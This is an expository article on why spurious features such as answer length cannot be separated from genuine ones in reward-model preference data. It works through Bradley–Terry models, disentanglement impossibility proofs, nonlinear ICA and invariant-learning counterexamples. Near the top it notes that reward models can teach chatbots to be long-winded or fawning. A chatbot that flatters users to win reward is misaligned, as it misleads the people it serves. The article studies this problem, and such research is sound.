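# Impossibility results for identifying spurious features without labels, environments or stated intent

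## What makes a feature spurious, and what would it mean to identify one?

Developers train chatbots using a reward model, a machine-learning model that scores answers. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model learns whatever predicts the choices, whether or not the developers want it to. If people tended to choose longer answers, or answers that flattered them, it may reward length or flattery as such, making the chatbot long-winded or fawning.

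Researchers call such features spurious and would like to find them automatically. A family of theorems shows that, for certain kinds of data, no procedure can separate the features people want from the ones they do not, however many examples it has. How much this matters depends on which of at least three meanings of "spurious" is used, since a feature can be spurious under one meaning and not under another.

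### Preference data and a running example

Preference data consist of pairs of answers to a prompt, each pair marked with the answer a person preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the switch from numerical ratings to such comparisons as the central move in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the whole training method. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard assumption behind it. A person attaches a hidden reward r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into choices:

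P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 in reward gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

A small example is enough for most of what follows. Three variables describe each pair of answers. X1 is +1 if the first answer is more correct and −1 if the second is. In the same way, X2 records which answer is longer, and Y records which one the annotator preferred. If a is the extra reward an answer gets over the other for being more correct, and b is the extra reward for being longer, the formula becomes P(Y = +1) = σ(a·X1 + b·X2).

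Suppose a = 2 and b = 0, so annotators do not care about length. Suppose also that the more correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Annotators then pick the more correct answer 88% of the time and the longer answer 73% of the time (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12). Length therefore predicts preference quite well, even though it does not influence the annotators' choices.

In real data the link is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were on average only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a language model told to favour length matched 57% to 58% of the human choices in two large datasets, compared with 50% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward in recent reward models, before any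 correction. Exceptions are common enough to build a test from. *BiasReducer* (2026) did this by selecting, from about 140,000 human votes, pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

### Three definitions of "spurious"

In the broad sense, a spurious feature predicts the preference label, but the reward model should not reward it. The three definitions differ in what they mean by "should not".

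The oldest definition, which Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces to a 1954 paper by Simon, calls a correlation spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Length is spurious in this sense if making an answer longer, with its correctness unchanged, would never alter which answer people prefer (b = 0 in the formula). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways such correlations arise. A third variable may influence both, as when a stronger language model writes answers that are both longer and more correct. Or the way someone collected the data may create the correlation. If a film dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, genre and rating will be correlated in the data.

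For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious when it has no direct effect on the true reward. Nobody observes the causal diagram, so they use an observable definition, under which a feature is spurious if it adds nothing to the expected reward once the prompt and the other features are known. The two definitions agree only under assumptions, including that features vary independently enough and that no hidden cause drives both features and reward. The first assumption is needed to rule out cases where, for example, the more correct answer is always the longer one. Correctness and length would then make each other redundant, and both would count as spurious under the observable definition.

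A second definition uses environments instead of causal diagrams. An environment is a known subset of the data, such as one source or one period, in which spurious correlations may have a different strength. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), following earlier work by Peters and colleagues, treats correlations that hold across environments as causal and the rest as spurious. In the earlier case where annotators ignore length, suppose we add a second data source in which the more correct answer is longer in only half the pairs. The longer answer wins 73% of the time in the first source and 50% in the second, while the more correct answer wins 88% of the time in both.

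Eisenstein thinks the causal and environmental definitions will usually agree, and gives the example of the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with favourable reviews. It is easy to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as a complaint, because the topics people write about vary between groups much more than the meanings of words do. But the two definitions do not always agree. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point to the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both and neither affects the other, yet the correlation is stable and a forecaster could use it.

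Under the third definition, a feature is spurious if it lies outside the intended construct, which is the quality that whoever commissions the reward model says the preference labels are meant to measure. Veitch and colleagues start from a similar idea, informally describing a spurious correlation as dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter. On their account, the analyst judges whether a model may use a film's genre to predict its rating, given the application.

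Even careful annotators can misread which quality they are meant to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators told to choose the more "helpful" answer, where one looks for information and another for emotional support. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer sincerely and consistently, but about a quality other than the one intended, so consistency checks will not reveal the mismatch.

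### One case, several verdicts

Now suppose the annotators do favour length, with a = 2 and b = 1. They choose the more correct answer 95% of the time when it is also the longer one, and 73% of the time when it is the shorter one. Length is a cause of their choices, so it is genuine by the causal definition. Whether it is genuine by the environmental definition depends on who labelled the other sources. If the commissioner wanted only correctness, length is spurious even though the annotators favour it.

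The table shows whether length is spurious in four situations where the commissioner wants only correctness. In the last two rows, correctness and length go together equally often in every source.

| Situation | Causal definition | Environmental definition | Intended construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators ignore length; correct answers tend to be longer in one source only | spurious | spurious | spurious |
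| Annotators ignore length; correct answers tend to be longer, equally so in every source | spurious | genuine | spurious |
| Annotators favour length in every source | genuine | genuine | spurious |
| Annotators favour length in one source only | genuine | spurious | spurious |

If a commissioner wanted thorough answers and considered length part of thoroughness, every entry in the last column would become "genuine", even though the data would be the same.

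The environmental definition also needs more careful wording than it usually gets. If a = 2 and b = 1 everywhere, but the more correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs in one source and 50% in another, then the longer answer wins 82% of the time in the first source and 61% in the second. The more correct answer's winning rate also falls, from 91% to 84%. Both correlations change between sources, even though both features cause the choices. A workable definition therefore has to test the features jointly, because testing them one at a time would classify correctness as spurious along with length.

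Real features can also be partly genuine. Lamparth and colleagues use length as the standard example, since a longer answer may be more comprehensive and may also be longer because it hedges. They cite work in which two methods for removing length bias more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Their own two-way classification generally counts such a feature as relevant. They also remark that anyone who targets a feature for removal has declared it spurious, which probably describes how most of this work proceeds.

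### How researchers use the word

Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and classified the reasons that 287 of them gave for objecting to a correlation. A paper could fall into more than one category. Generalisation to new data came up in 126 papers, relevance to the task in 104, harm in 80, and likeness to human reasoning in 53. Only 12 papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition.

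On their reading, relevance depends on the task the researcher has in mind. One of their examples is a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The correct label is "tench". The 1,000 permitted labels don't include "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. With a different list of labels, the angler in the same photograph would matter. Generalisation involves a similar choice. No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution of data, so somebody has to decide which distributions count, and the second definition therefore includes part of the third.

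The study provides evidence of how papers use the term, based on two authors' coding of what the papers say. It does not show that an objective definition is impossible, since the causal one is objective. It suggests that researchers who complain of length bias usually have the third definition in mind. The definition used in *BiasReducer* is consistent with this, because it treats length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers independent of quality, and someone still has to say what quality is.

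Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to reach a related conclusion, that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. Sentiment in the grammar depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective, yet the grammar can be set so that, for example, 75% of pizza reviews are favourable. It can also be set so that negated and plain sentences are equally common. "Delicious" then appears as often in bad reviews as in good ones, even though replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of any review. Correlation with the label therefore does not show whether a feature affects it.

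### What it would mean to identify a spurious feature

A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions and with unlimited samples, the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Two accounts of how the data arose are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of observed data. If two equivalent accounts imply different values for a quantity, that quantity is not identifiable. A method that works only from the data behaves the same way under both accounts, so it must be wrong under at least one of them, no matter how much more data of the same kind it receives.

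The Bradley–Terry formula gives a harmless example of non-identifiability. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Choice probabilities can therefore identify differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, but not absolute rewards.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar spell out the further assumptions needed to interpret those differences causally. One is that no hidden trait of the annotators influences both what they see and what they like. For example, medical experts ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers, so a reward model could wrongly learn that people in general prefer jargon. Another is that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring. This is unrealistic for raw text, so Kobalczyk and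 van der Schaar instead require that every combination of the underlying features can occur.

When that last condition fails, the problem is no longer harmless. Suppose the more correct answer is also the longer one in every pair, so that X1 = X2 throughout. Annotators might be following correctness (a = 2, b = 0) or length (a = 0, b = 2). Both accounts give σ(2·X1) for every pair in the data, as does any other split with a + b = 2. They differ only on pairs in which the more correct answer is the shorter one, and the data contains none. The first account gives the correct answer in such a pair an 88% chance of winning, and the second gives it 12%. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. For instance, pairs of equal length can't be used to measure a preference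 for length.

A strong but imperfect correlation poses a different problem from a perfect one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, with a true reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. As they raised the correlation between the two scores from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on new pairs like those in training, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. They state that identifiability did not fail here, because enough data would have determined the true reward, but informative pairs were scarce.

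The definition also determines what one has to recover. Under the causal definition, it is whether b is zero. Under the environmental definition, it is how relations differ between sources, which requires knowing that there are sources. Under the intended-construct definition, it is what the commissioner intends. Two commissioners with different aims can hold the same dataset, so the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y cannot be used to tell which aim applies, and no theorem is needed to show this. It is harder to establish how far data settle the causal and environmental questions, and whether anything short of an explicit statement can stand in for intent, particularly when annotators share a bias.

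### What the learner has to work with

Impossibility results hold relative to a kind of data. From least to most, a learning method may have:

1. Answers only, with no record of anyone's choice.
2. Answers and preferences, which adds Y.
3. Answers, preferences and some side information, meaning anything further that helps to tell spurious from genuine features.

Side information comes in several forms, which cannot be neatly ranked by strength. Environment labels record which source or period each pair came from. Group labels mark each example with the value of a suspected spurious feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, forms groups by combining that value with the class label, which in the running example separates wins by longer answers from wins by shorter ones. In an intervention, someone deliberately changes one feature, for example by padding an answer without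 altering its content, and asks for a new judgement. A statement of intent specifies what the labels are supposed to measure.

The running example makes the learner's task easier by supplying correctness and length as ready-made features. A real method starts from text, where correctness is harder to measure than length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that when features are learned with few or no labels for them, the reward model may rely on length or formatting instead of what people actually responded to.

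"Without labels" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that there are no preference labels, so Y is missing and only the answers remain, or that there are preference labels but no labels showing which features are spurious. Each case needs its own argument, because Y carries information about what annotators respond to, and an impossibility result proved without Y may not hold when Y is available.

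## Can unlabelled data alone separate spurious from genuine features?

Suppose a developer has a large collection of chatbot answers but no record of which ones people preferred. A method could still try to separate the qualities that vary among the answers, such as correctness and length, and leave someone else to decide which to reward. Researchers call these qualities latent factors because nobody observes them directly. They call a representation disentangled if each of its coordinates varies with a single factor, so that changing only an answer's length moves just one coordinate.

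*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone, even if the underlying factors are statistically independent. The proof generalises a symmetry that is easy to see with two factors.

### Rotating correctness and length

Give each answer a score z1 for correctness and a score z2 for length. Suppose that across answers the two scores are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the two scores determine the text completely, x = g(z1, z2). That is a drastic simplification, but it makes the learner's task easier. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

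u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

Long, correct answers score high on u1, and long, incorrect ones score high on u2. One could call these factors "thoroughness" and "padding", and both would seem plausible on a list of ways answers differ.

The joint density of z1 and z2 is exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2)/2π, which depends only on z1² + z2². The rotation preserves area and keeps this sum the same, since u1² + u2² = z1² + z2², so thoroughness and padding are also independent standard normal variables. The old scores are z1 = (u1 − u2)/√2 and z2 = (u1 + u2)/√2. Substituting these into g gives a recipe that produces the same texts, equally often, from thoroughness and padding.

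The two accounts are observationally equivalent but have different factors. If correctness rises by 1 and length stays the same, thoroughness rises by 0.71 and padding falls by 0.71. A coordinate that tracks only correctness is therefore perfectly disentangled under one account and an even mixture of thoroughness and padding under the other. Rotating the factors by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such account.

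Statisticians have known about this problem for decades from factor analysis, which explains observed variables as linear mixtures of hidden ones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain it intuitively in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, and n variables have about n²/2 covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of the matrix that mixes the factors.

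When the mixing is linear, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent factors up to their order, sign and scale, provided at most one of them is normal. It works because rotating independent factors that aren't normal generally makes them dependent. If both scores were uniform, for example, the answers would fill a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would make the new factors dependent, because an extreme value of thoroughness would force padding towards its middle value. The theorem shows that non-normality is no longer enough to identify the factors once the mixing may be nonlinear.

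### The theorem and its proof

Let z = (z1, …, zd) consist of at least two independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z1)·…·p(zd). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor: ∂fi/∂zj ≠ 0 for all i and j, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

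*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the full proof. The proof builds f by transforming any set of independent factors into normally distributed ones, rotating them, and then reversing the first transformation.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, gi(zi) = P(factor i ≤ zi). The percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each depends on one factor only, so nothing has mixed yet.
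2. Replace each percentile by the matching value of a standard normal variable, using h = ψ⁻¹, where ψ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The factors are now independent standard normals, whatever they were at the start.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard normals, for the same reason as in the two-factor example, but each coordinate now contains a share of every factor.
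4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. This restores the original distribution of each coordinate and leaves the mixing in place.

The combined function is f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g. By the chain rule, ∂fi/∂zj equals the matrix entry Aij multiplied and divided by slopes that are nonzero almost everywhere, so it can be zero only if Aij is zero.

The remaining step is to find suitable matrices. Let α be any number between 0 and 0.5, and let v be the vector with first entry √α and every other entry √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Its squared entries sum to 1. Let A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Then AᵀA = I − 4vvᵀ + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I, so A is orthogonal. Its entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² on the diagonal and −2vᵢvⱼ elsewhere, all nonzero. Each α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many such maps. With two factors, α ≈ 0.146 gives the 45-degree mixture from the example, apart from order and signs.

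The construction also works for uniform scores, where the plain rotation failed. For example, an answer at the 84th percentile for correctness and the 50th for length has normal scores of 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71. Converting back to percentiles puts the answer at the 76th percentile of one new factor and the 24th of the other. Across all answers, the new percentiles are uniform and independent, like the old ones.

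Suppose a method finds a representation that disentangles the factors z. The factors f(z) explain the same data equally well, but the representation is entangled with respect to them. Since the data cannot distinguish the two accounts, the method must be wrong under at least one of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data would not help.

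### The older result on nonlinear mixtures

None of this surprised specialists in nonlinear ICA, the attempt to recover independent factors from an arbitrary smooth, invertible mixture. The basic obstacle goes back to a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. For any two variables x1 and x2, take the percentile of x2 among cases that share the same value of x1:

g(ξ1, ξ2) = P(x2 < ξ2 | x1 = ξ1)

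This new variable is always independent of x1. For instance, an answer's correctness percentile among answers of the same length is independent of its length, however strongly length and correctness are correlated. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the underlying components if independence were the only criterion. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) constructs families of such solutions and shows that infinitely many exist whenever the mixing function is unrestricted.

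Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation on Darmois's work. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and claim that their main new contribution is to explicitly construct factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

Darmois's trick has a simple counterpart in the running example, where X1 records which answer in a pair is more correct, X2 records which is longer, and the two agree in 80% of pairs. Let W = X1·X2, which is +1 when the more correct answer is also the longer one. If the two answers appear in random order, W is independent of X1 and X2 individually. A search for independent factors would therefore reject the pair of correctness and length, which are correlated. It would accept either correctness with W or length with W, and independence gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs over the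 other.

The theorem assumes independent factors, but worries about spurious features usually start from dependent ones. If length were independent of correctness and of everything else that people respond to, it could predict their choices only by influencing them. Locatello and colleagues, who proved the theorem, expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors. Dependence by itself does not help the learner, because it removes a constraint that the true factors would otherwise have to satisfy.

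### Fourteen thousand models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary data does not rule out methods that work on the data people have. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility with over 12,000 models, and with over 14,000 in the 2020 version. They used mostly synthetic images, because whoever generates an image knows its true factors, such as the shape, size and position of an object.

The researchers compared six methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, here ten, and then reconstructs the image from them. Each method adds its own pressure to make these numbers disentangled. The researchers ran every method at six strengths of that pressure, with 50 random seeds, on eight data sets, and scored the results with seven measures of disentanglement. They used the same network design throughout.

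On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. These shares varied widely. For one measure, the method alone explained 1% of the variance on one data set and 90% on another. In many cases, a poor setting with a favourable seed scored higher than a good setting with an unfavourable seed.

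Variation between runs matters because the good runs are hard to identify without labels. Every measure of disentanglement in the study requires the true factors, and quantities available without them, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. The researchers also tried using labels, where they existed, to choose a setting, then reusing that setting in other runs. With a new seed on the same data set and the same measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 81.9% of the time. The figure fell to 59.6% on a different data set, and to 52.7%, barely better than chance, when the measure also differed.

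Even with labels, the ranking of models depended on the measure. Two models that looked about equally disentangled to the eye scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure, but 0.77 and 0.94 on another.

The study covers one family of methods from the late 2010s, one network design and simple images with a handful of independent factors. The theorem requires a density, so it does not strictly apply to these factors, which take discrete values, but the difficulty arose anyway. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that even imprecise labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets.

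Later work also found sensitivity to the seed in language models. Sparse autoencoders, a central tool for finding features in these models without labels, describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same activity of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the overlap is often less than half and that frequent and clearly meaningful features are the most stable.

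*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that fail to reappear individually across training runs still span, as a group, much the same subspace. This resembles the rotated example, where all the accounts share the same plane and differ only in their axes. The parallel is only suggestive, because runs with different seeds can also produce different features when training settles on different imperfect solutions. Agreement between runs would not prove much either, because a biased method can also be consistent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability as getting approximately the same features from independent training runs on unlimited data, and a method biased towards thoroughness and padding could meet that standard perfectly.

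### What later results added

The impossibility result still holds for arbitrary mixtures, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) restates it as the starting point for new work. Progress has come from adding assumptions, broadly of two kinds.

Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that factors become identifiable if the data form a time series with enough structure, or if a recorded variable, such as the time segment, shifts the distribution of every factor. In the second case, the factors must be independent within each segment, so each segment adds constraints that an incorrect set of factors would have to satisfy. This side information is much like environment labels, so the learner is no longer using unlabelled data alone.

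The other approach restricts how factors may shape the data. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles locally. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes sparsity, meaning that each factor influences a limited and suitably distinctive set of observed variables. Its guarantee fails if even one factor breaks this condition. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) recovers part of the guarantee for the factors that meet the condition. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) assumes nothing about how the factors are distributed except that each can vary freely around any point. Its simplest condition is that each factor acts on a separate set of coordinates, as when different objects occupy different pixels.

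*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the 2019 theorem. It assumes that changing one factor always moves the observation in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other factor, and it places a further technical condition on how those directions vary. Under these conditions, independent factors are identifiable if at most one of them is normally distributed. Dependent factors are also identifiable if they have bounded ranges and every combination of values can occur.

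The second result is useful here because it allows the factors to be correlated. Its condition on combinations can still hold if correct answers are usually longer, but not if they are always longer. The result still does not solve the rotated example, because rotating two independent normal factors that act in perpendicular directions with equal strength gives another such pair. Requiring perpendicular directions therefore does not rule out thoroughness and padding.

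Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular directions fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the true factors, so a good fit did not show that the factors were right. The standard VAE happens to tend towards perpendicular directions, which helps to explain why the older methods partly succeeded. When the researchers removed that tendency, one disentanglement score on a standard image set fell from 0.53 to 0.18, averaged over ten seeds.

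Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires an inductive bias in the method and data that match it. Simon and colleagues present their work as a challenge to this impossibility result, but it is better read as supplying one such bias, the assumption that factors influence the data in perpendicular directions. Whether text satisfies this assumption is an open question. A method must first represent answers as numbers, and stretching one axis of that numerical space can make perpendicular directions oblique, so the choice of representation is part of the assumption. It is not obvious that correctness and length would act in perpendicular directions under any of the usual representations.

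### Separating factors and sorting them

Even if the assumptions hold and a method separates correctness from length perfectly, it returns only two columns of numbers. The guarantees of Simon and colleagues allow any reordering of the factors and any one-to-one rescaling of each, so the output doesn't show which column is correctness, whether a high value in the length column means long or short, or which column to reward.

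Separating factors is a different problem from sorting them into genuine and spurious, and the sorting problem has its own impossibility proof, which doesn't rely on rotations. The weights a and b are those annotators give to correctness and length. Suppose some annotators follow correctness alone (a = 2, b = 0) and others follow length alone (a = 0, b = 2). The distribution of unlabelled answers is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on a or b, so it cannot determine whether length is spurious in the causal sense. The environmental definition also requires preferences, and the commissioner's intentions aren't in the data. All this remains true even if the learner is given correctness and length as already separated factors.

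The argument assumes that preferences did not influence which answers entered the collection. Answers from a chatbot already trained on human choices, or answers that forum users had voted to the top, would contain information about what people like, which amounts to indirect preference labels.

Separating the factors would still be useful, because sorting them goes wrong without it. If annotators follow correctness alone, the reward is 2·z1, which in the rotated factors is 1.41·u1 − 1.41·u2. Someone who inspected thoroughness (u1) and padding (u2) might reasonably declare padding spurious and delete it. That would leave 1.41·u1 = z1 + z2, which rewards length as much as correctness, although the annotators never cared about length. With the right factors, a person could go through a short list and mark each one as wanted or unwanted.

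*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) shows the two steps in a working system. A sparse autoencoder extracts features without preference labels, and a language model describes each one from examples of text that activate it. The researchers then class a feature as positive or negative according to whether its activation correlates with human preferences. This second step needs preference data, which unlabelled answers don't provide, and the correlation may still be spurious. In the running example, the longer answer wins 73% of the time even when annotators ignore length, so a length feature would count as positive.

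## Do preference labels settle which feature is spurious?

Unlabelled answers contain no information about what annotators respond to, and recording which answers they prefer only partly solves this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that when data come from several environments and nobody has recorded which environment each example came from, the features and labels do not determine which features are spurious. However, the proof allows a spurious feature to be an effect of the label, and an answer's length cannot be an effect of a judgement that somebody makes later. Preference data therefore need a different argument, based on qualities of answers that nobody measured.

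### Two processes that give the same data

Lin and colleagues use the causal definition, under which a feature is invariant if it directly causes the label and spurious otherwise. Their counterexample has two features, X1 and X2, and a label Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The data are split evenly between two environments.

In the first process, X1 causes Y, and Y equals X1 with probability 0.75 in both environments. X2 then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, so X2 is spurious. In the second process, X2 causes Y, and Y equals X2 with probability 0.85 in both environments. X1 then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, so X1 is spurious.

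Someone who receives the pooled data sees only averages. The average of 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.85, and the average of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.75. In both processes, therefore, X1 matches the label 75% of the time, X2 matches it 85% of the time, and whether one matches is independent of whether the other does. Multiplying gives the same four probabilities:

| Which features match Y | X1 causes Y | X2 causes Y | Probability |
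|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| X1 only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| X2 only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Each row divides equally between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so the processes are observationally equivalent, and any method that uses only the pooled data will be wrong for at least one of them. Environment labels would distinguish the processes, because the cause, unlike the spurious feature, matches the label equally often in both environments.

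### Why the swap always works

Theorem 1 of *ZIN* extends the example to any pooled distribution. If the invariant features are Xv and the spurious ones are Xs, another process with invariant features X′v and spurious features X′s gives the same distribution of observed data, even though X′v differs from Xv and includes something from Xs.

The proof is short. With one feature of each kind, it builds a process in which the spurious feature comes first and causes the label:

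1. Draw X′v from the distribution of Xs.
2. Draw a random number η1 between 0 and 1, and let Y′ be the value at that quantile of the distribution of Y given Xs = X′v. In the example, if X2 = 1, then Y′ is 0 when η1 is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise.
3. Draw a second random number η2, and use it in the same way to draw X′s from the distribution of Xv given Y and Xs.

The new process has the joint distribution P(Xs)·P(Y | Xs)·P(Xv | Y, Xs), which equals the original distribution, P(Xv, Xs, Y). The theorem also covers a learner who sees only a mixture of the features, such as a text or an image. The new process mixes its two features in the same way but takes them in the opposite order, so the observations don't change either. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious ones.

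The theorem is very general because it relies only on the chain rule of probability, which lets one factorise a joint distribution in any order, and it needs no fine-tuning of the numbers. For the same reason it is not very surprising, and Lin and colleagues compare it to the known difficulty of inferring the direction of causation from a joint distribution. The proof does not limit how contorted the rebuilt mechanisms can be, so an assumption about which mechanisms are realistic could exclude the swap.

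The theorem's proof matches the pooled distribution but, unlike the example, does not construct environments in which the new spurious feature varies. Such environments are usually easy to construct, as the example does by splitting 0.75 into 0.8 and 0.7. The theorem also does not rule out success on a particular dataset, since a method that always chose X1 would be right whenever X1 was the cause.

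Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar result for graph data, such as molecules. In their example, both features match the label 80% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping them makes no difference. They exclude such ties by assuming that the invariant and spurious features never predict the label equally well and that the same one predicts it better in every environment. They state that this assumption also resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but by itself it does not. In that counterexample, X2 is the better predictor in both environments of both processes, so both processes satisfy the assumption. Identifying the spurious feature also requires knowing whether the better predictor is the cause. For this, their method relies on a helper model that picks up the spurious feature.

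### The same test with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. In CMNIST, an existing benchmark with the same probabilities as the first process, the label depends on the digit's shape and the colour depends on the label. They built the second set, MCOLOR, from the second process, so the label depends on the colour and the shape depends on the label. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a model that used only that feature should score about 10% on either set. A model that used only the cause should score about 75% on CMNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

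The comparison was between ordinary training and three methods designed to avoid spurious features. Learning from failures (LfF) concentrates on examples that a simple model gets wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an initial model to guess the environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) receives the true environment labels and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

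| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

MCOLOR suggests that EIIL favoured shape on both datasets. From CMNIST alone, EIIL would seem to find genuine features without environment labels, and it did slightly better there than IRM, which had them. Ordinary training favoured colour on both datasets, which makes sense if only accuracy matters, because the label matches colour in 65% of the cases where shape and colour disagree (0.2125 out of 0.325).

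On the training data, ordinary training had an accuracy of 86.4% on one set and 86.3% on the other, and LfF had 76.7% and 76.6%. The scores are nearly equal, as we would expect if the two sets are indistinguishable without environment labels. IRM, which uses environment labels and so can distinguish the sets, scored 71.4% and 84.9%.

These experiments illustrate the algebra but do not show how often real data resemble MCOLOR. A method whose built-in preferences usually fit the data could still be useful.

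### Answers come before judgements

In both of Lin and colleagues' processes, the spurious feature comes after the label, as it does in much related theory. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, gives this ordering as an example of the data it covers. Chen, Bian and colleagues generate both parts of each graph from the label. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues construct datasets in which, under a hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can find the invariant feature even when the environments are known. They also generate the spurious feature from the label, by adding noise to a multiple of it.

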